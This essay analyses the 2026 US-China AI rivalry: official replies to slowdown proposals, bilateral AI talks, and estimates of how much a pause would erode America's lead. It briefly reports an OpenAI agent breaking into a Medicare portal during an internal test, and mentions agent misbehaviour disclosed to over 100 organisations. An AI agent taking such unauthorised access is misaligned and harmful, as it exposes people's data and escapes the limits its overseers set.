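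The replies are evidence that the race argument describes what governments do. The officials best placed to require a slowdown refused, and Johnson and Bessent cited China as a reason. The replies are weaker evidence that the argument is correct, because none of the three officials explained how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down a little.

### The replies from Beijing

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. China also dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, though it seems to have come from the foreign ministry.

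The experts Qi interviewed gave more detailed reasons for seeing the proposal as containment. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, and predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of danger an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they themselves would do to others.

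Ma was wrong about the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their training the month before. But he and the others had good reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had openly asked America to restrict China's chips so that America would stay ahead. A measure meant to make an American slowdown safe looked to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, much as the security dilemma would suggest.

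The Chinese reaction therefore does not show that China would reject every proposal to slow down, because America never offered a joint slowdown without also tightening its chip controls. Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount suggests that China might have refused such an offer too, but he was speaking as an adviser at a panel, not giving the government's answer to a formal proposal.

### Talks and a voluntary accord

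Even so, the US and Chinese governments were already talking. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that during trade negotiations in the United States in September, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under those negotiations. On 25 September, as Xi finished a visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents.

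*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November, while the White House said "by November". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected America's wording, without adopting it.

The channel may be hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that both would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would be of little use if neither government knew what had happened, and companies can be slow to report. OpenAI, for example, told Australia nothing about the Medicare breach for 83 days. Kyle Chan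 of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the relationship might allow little more than these limited results. He said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which complicated any cooperation. He still expected the dialogue to help both governments understand the risks.

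The talks refute the claim that rivals in an AI race cannot cooperate at all, but neither government agreed to build anything more slowly.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the accord advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Within three weeks of his earlier essay, the White House had taken up part of his first step, but it still rejected slower development.

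### November and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected both countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

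Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability".

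Bessent said Trump and Xi's understanding that humans must take part in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said American companies still had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the AI exchange due in November had taken place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that China's commerce ministry had announced a first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that it was much easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chips. The AI exchange may have happened privately or as part of the summit.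 The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Amodei had meanwhile moved from voluntary steps to legislation. In his November essay he proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which implies that a great enough danger would outweigh the race.

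### Fear of China and other motives

It is impossible to know whether Washington would have responded differently in the autumn of 2026 if China had not been a rival. Trump's words suggest that it might not have. He called fear of AI a hoax, and if it is one, there is nothing to gain by slowing down, whatever China does. He had already revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Johnson trusted companies to regulate themselves, a view that would lead him to oppose a slowdown even without a rival.

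The accord offers a small clue about the White House's motives. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed compulsory outside audits for the largest developers, but the White House accepted a promise of voluntary ones. An audit need not slow a company much, so rivalry with China does not easily explain this choice. A general dislike of regulation or pressure from the industry would explain it more easily. An advocate of racing could reply that binding rules tend to grow stricter over time.

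China's motives are just as mixed. Its leaders want AI for economic growth, which gave them reason to reject a slowdown even without an AI race. They may also have refused because the proposal came with demands for tighter chip controls. The foreign ministry would have made much the same statement in either case.

The November chip rules are some of the better evidence that fear of China affects American decisions. They took business away from companies that rent out computing power, and the administration imposed them three days before a friendly summit. It would have had little reason to do so if it cited China only to please the technology industry, although it still let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence.

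## Estimates of what slowing would cost the American lead

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. This would be right if China's speed did not depend on America's, but several analysts have tried to estimate how much China keeps up by following American work.

### Months behind

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), uses that index and one from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to place Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight models with those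 of earlier closed ones. Both of the leading open-weight models it tested in 2026 were Chinese.

| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch's index, Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | About 5 |
| Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3, July 2026 (scaling01) | About 1.5 |
| Hacking tests, open-weight models, 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 |
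| Hacking tests, open-weight models, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 |

The two indexes give different results for Kimi K3 because they emphasize different skills. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which Kimi K3 does well. Epoch's method estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. On Epoch's advanced mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than an American model seven months older. Moonshot had published 35 test results, but none on hacking and hardly any on mathematics. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart later found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking.

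SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold across three metrics. It also found that companies' own test scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with a similar difference for American and Chinese companies.

All the figures in the table show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government deciding whether to slow down would rather know how long China will take to match today's American models, which may be a longer time. By extending the past trend, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months (range roughly nine to 14) after its release.

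Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri used to show the lead shrinking, compares scores on particular tests. On one test of general reasoning, the American advantage fell from 13.5% to 8.1% in about a year, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. The size of a gap in scores does not show how long closing it would take. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026, or almost seven months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI measured the actual lag at four months, presumably because the best closed models had recently been improving faster than usual.

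Estimates of the American lead also change quickly. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that experts thought China appeared to be erasing the lead that year. But the Chinese model Kimi K3 had already fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index. By November, the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime.

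### Compute

Estimates of America's advantage in compute differ even more than estimates of its lead in months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the national ratio at nine to one, but thinks a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese companies, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

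The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A country's total includes the computers that serve customers, and a start-up such as Zhipu has much less compute than a giant such as Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Still, the figures of 3.5 and 16 are hard to reconcile, and which one is used affects how much China seems to depend on America.

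### How much China gains by following

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The first figure rests mainly on Epoch's average. The second comes from IFP, which used the past relationship between compute and capability to estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the few published experiments on distillation to estimate that copying American models shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

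According to ChinaTalk, both figures may be too low. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, which might add two months to the real lead. Labs that are behind also have ways to catch up besides distillation. American companies pay high prices for new training data and simulated tasks on which models practise, and the suppliers often sell the same things more widely and cheaply a few months later. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly argues that a lab can be months behind because it gets such materials later, even if its research is no worse.

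IFP's estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio. If capability rises by equal steps each time compute doubles, its ratio of 16 is four doublings, each adding about 3.25 months to the lead. Parrack's national ratio of nine would then produce a lead of about ten months, and his ratio of 3.5 between companies a lead of about six. At 3.5, compute would explain the whole American lead, and China would be gaining almost nothing by following.

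There is direct evidence that China gains something from American models. Five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, according to an Anthropic report cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can be very effective. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

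Epoch is more cautious about the size of the benefit, because the gain varies enormously from test to test. It guesses that distillation could let a company reach nearly the same broad capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. That fits IFP's figure, since closing half of a 16-fold gap, counted in doublings, means getting about four times as much from each chip. Epoch expects a much smaller gain from copying published methods, which American companies can also do.

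### The catch-up calculation

Suppose America leads by 6.5 months and cuts its progress to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up after 13 months. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it lacks American models to follow, it gains only a quarter of a month every month and catches up after 26. The time to catch up is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds.

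| China's speed | America at half speed | America at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 months | 26 months |
| 90% | 16 months | 43 months |
| 75% | 26 months | Never |
| 60% | 65 months | Never |

The three-quarters figure is an assumption, but IFP's estimate implies a similar figure. If China working alone would reach today's American level in 13 months, then in 26 months it would be 13 months of progress past that level, as would America at half speed.

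However, this assumes that the American work China has already copied doesn't help its own research. Chinese companies now have better models and methods than they could have developed alone. The more they can build on these, the closer the answer is to 13 months.

If China's speed is fixed, America could run at half speed for 13 months before losing its lead. That would delay its progress by 6.5 months, which is the whole lead, consistent with Amodei's rule. If China slows down when America does, America could keep to half speed for 26 months, a delay of 13 months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels. Even one extra year is therefore out of reach if China doesn't slow down, but just about possible if it does.

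### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's analysis, limiting inputs such as compute would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. Going by IFP's figures, American companies that halved their compute would lose about 3.25 months of the 13-month lead that their chips should give them. China would still close some of the remaining gap through distillation. If it closed half the gap, America would lead by about five months, and if it closed a fixed 6.5 months, by about three. Cutting compute to a quarter would leave a lead of about three months in the first case and none in the second.

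This calculation applies to a cut after which the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays constant. If America instead held its compute fixed while China kept adding chips, the lead would continue to shrink.

By contrast, ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably leave the real gap unchanged and might even widen it. If following American companies saves China about six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. Any revenue that American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

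If American companies delayed releasing their models, China would appear to be catching up, because outsiders can rank only released models. In July, scaling01 suspected that this was already happening, and that Kimi K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding back their best models. Officials who relied on public rankings might respond by demanding more speed. Delaying releases would also do little to reduce the danger that prompted the 2026 proposals, since the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of an internal test.

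### The Forethought analysis

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety and asks only whether America could do it and stay ahead. He has in mind a cap on the compute that companies use for research, while they go on selling AI services as before. He thinks America could stay ahead because its real advantage is in compute and would last for years, whereas its lead in research is only a few months.

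He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable, because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more machines. Those two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the American company halved its research compute, it would keep about 70% of its speed and still be about a third faster than its Chinese counterpart. It would have to give up about 70% of its research compute for the two to be equally fast.

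Epoch finds that the gap in capability has not changed much since 2023, although the American lead should have grown steadily if American companies were so much faster. Perhaps distillation has cancelled out the extra speed. If so, an American company that slowed down while distillation continued might fall behind sooner than Parrack's numbers imply. Parrack argues that pacing would give companies time to protect their models and secrets, but they would have to use the time for that.

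Parrack also thinks a slower pace might not delay progress much overall, because OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Avoiding such problems would save some time, but a year at half speed means six months of lost progress, so the time saved would probably offset only a mild slowdown.

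Parrack argues that even if China caught up in research, America could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and America used the same amount for its own research, America would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. This is reassuring only if both countries' models are about equally good. Extra AI systems would give limited help in defending software against a model that could find flaws they could not detect.

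### Smuggling, theft and new algorithms

Both analyses assume that America keeps its advantage in chips. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take to China, and the high end of an April 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is more than five times the low end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese chipmakers to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial, and expects China to rely partly on smuggling until then.

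Stricter enforcement seems to have an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because it lost access to rented chips elsewhere in Asia, and suggests that this, together with new defences against distillation, could put China up to nine months behind. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a follower can train on those.

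Theft could quickly erase the American lead, whether or not America slowed. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets.

A Chinese breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to prevent. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train the comparable o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch still doubts that companies short of compute will generally find new methods faster, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tencent's Yao Shunyu thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Both presumably assumed that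 America would not slow down.

Qian finds that other advantages credited to China would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. However, 80,000 Hours notes that more and more of the top researchers who study in China are staying in the country.

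### Research that AI does for itself

The most serious objection is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. The American defence think tank CNAS (2025) expects an advantage in compute to reinforce itself. Epoch likewise expects companies with more compute to pull further ahead once they can run many AI systems as researchers. Some pacing proposals would limit this kind of research, so America would be restricting the process most likely to extend its lead.

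A lead of a given number of months is also a larger advantage when progress is faster. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model 6.5 months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, a model with the same lead could handle tasks more than nine times as long.

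If America held back from automating AI research and China did not, a small Chinese lead could grow into a large one before America responded. The catch-up table cannot show this because it is based on constant speeds. But China would have to automate its research with far fewer chips, which, judging by Parrack's numbers, would probably make that research slower. America's advantage in chips would protect it much less if progress depended mostly on a few ideas that need little compute to test.

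It is also doubtful that America would benefit much from a lead it had regained, or had lengthened through controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable products. It cites data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. If that is right, America gains less from staying ahead, and so loses less by slowing down. Someone who expects automated research to produce a decisive advantage would reply that the popularity of today's coding models is irrelevant to that prediction.

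### Who gains from chip controls

Amodei made tighter chip controls part of his case for pacing. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also recommends extending the American lead, building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, and finding ways to monitor other countries' compute without their help. But IFP estimates that each doubling of the compute ratio adds only about three months to the lead, and China could recover some of that time through distillation.

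Controls would help American AI companies commercially, because Chinese models are cheap and popular. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that America would be most likely to succeed in talking to China about safety if it had kept its compute advantage. Anthropic has a financial interest in that conclusion, although its measures against distillation might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, and the owners of Asian data centres have lost Chinese tenants. Huawei gains, because DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

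Whether pacing needs stricter controls depends on why China is close behind. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones enough to make a treaty unnecessary. It acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

Measures against distillation would also weaken this effect. They would lengthen America's lead, but a Chinese company that had learned to manage without American models would not slow down when America produced fewer of them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has already banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and that overtaking that way would be difficult.
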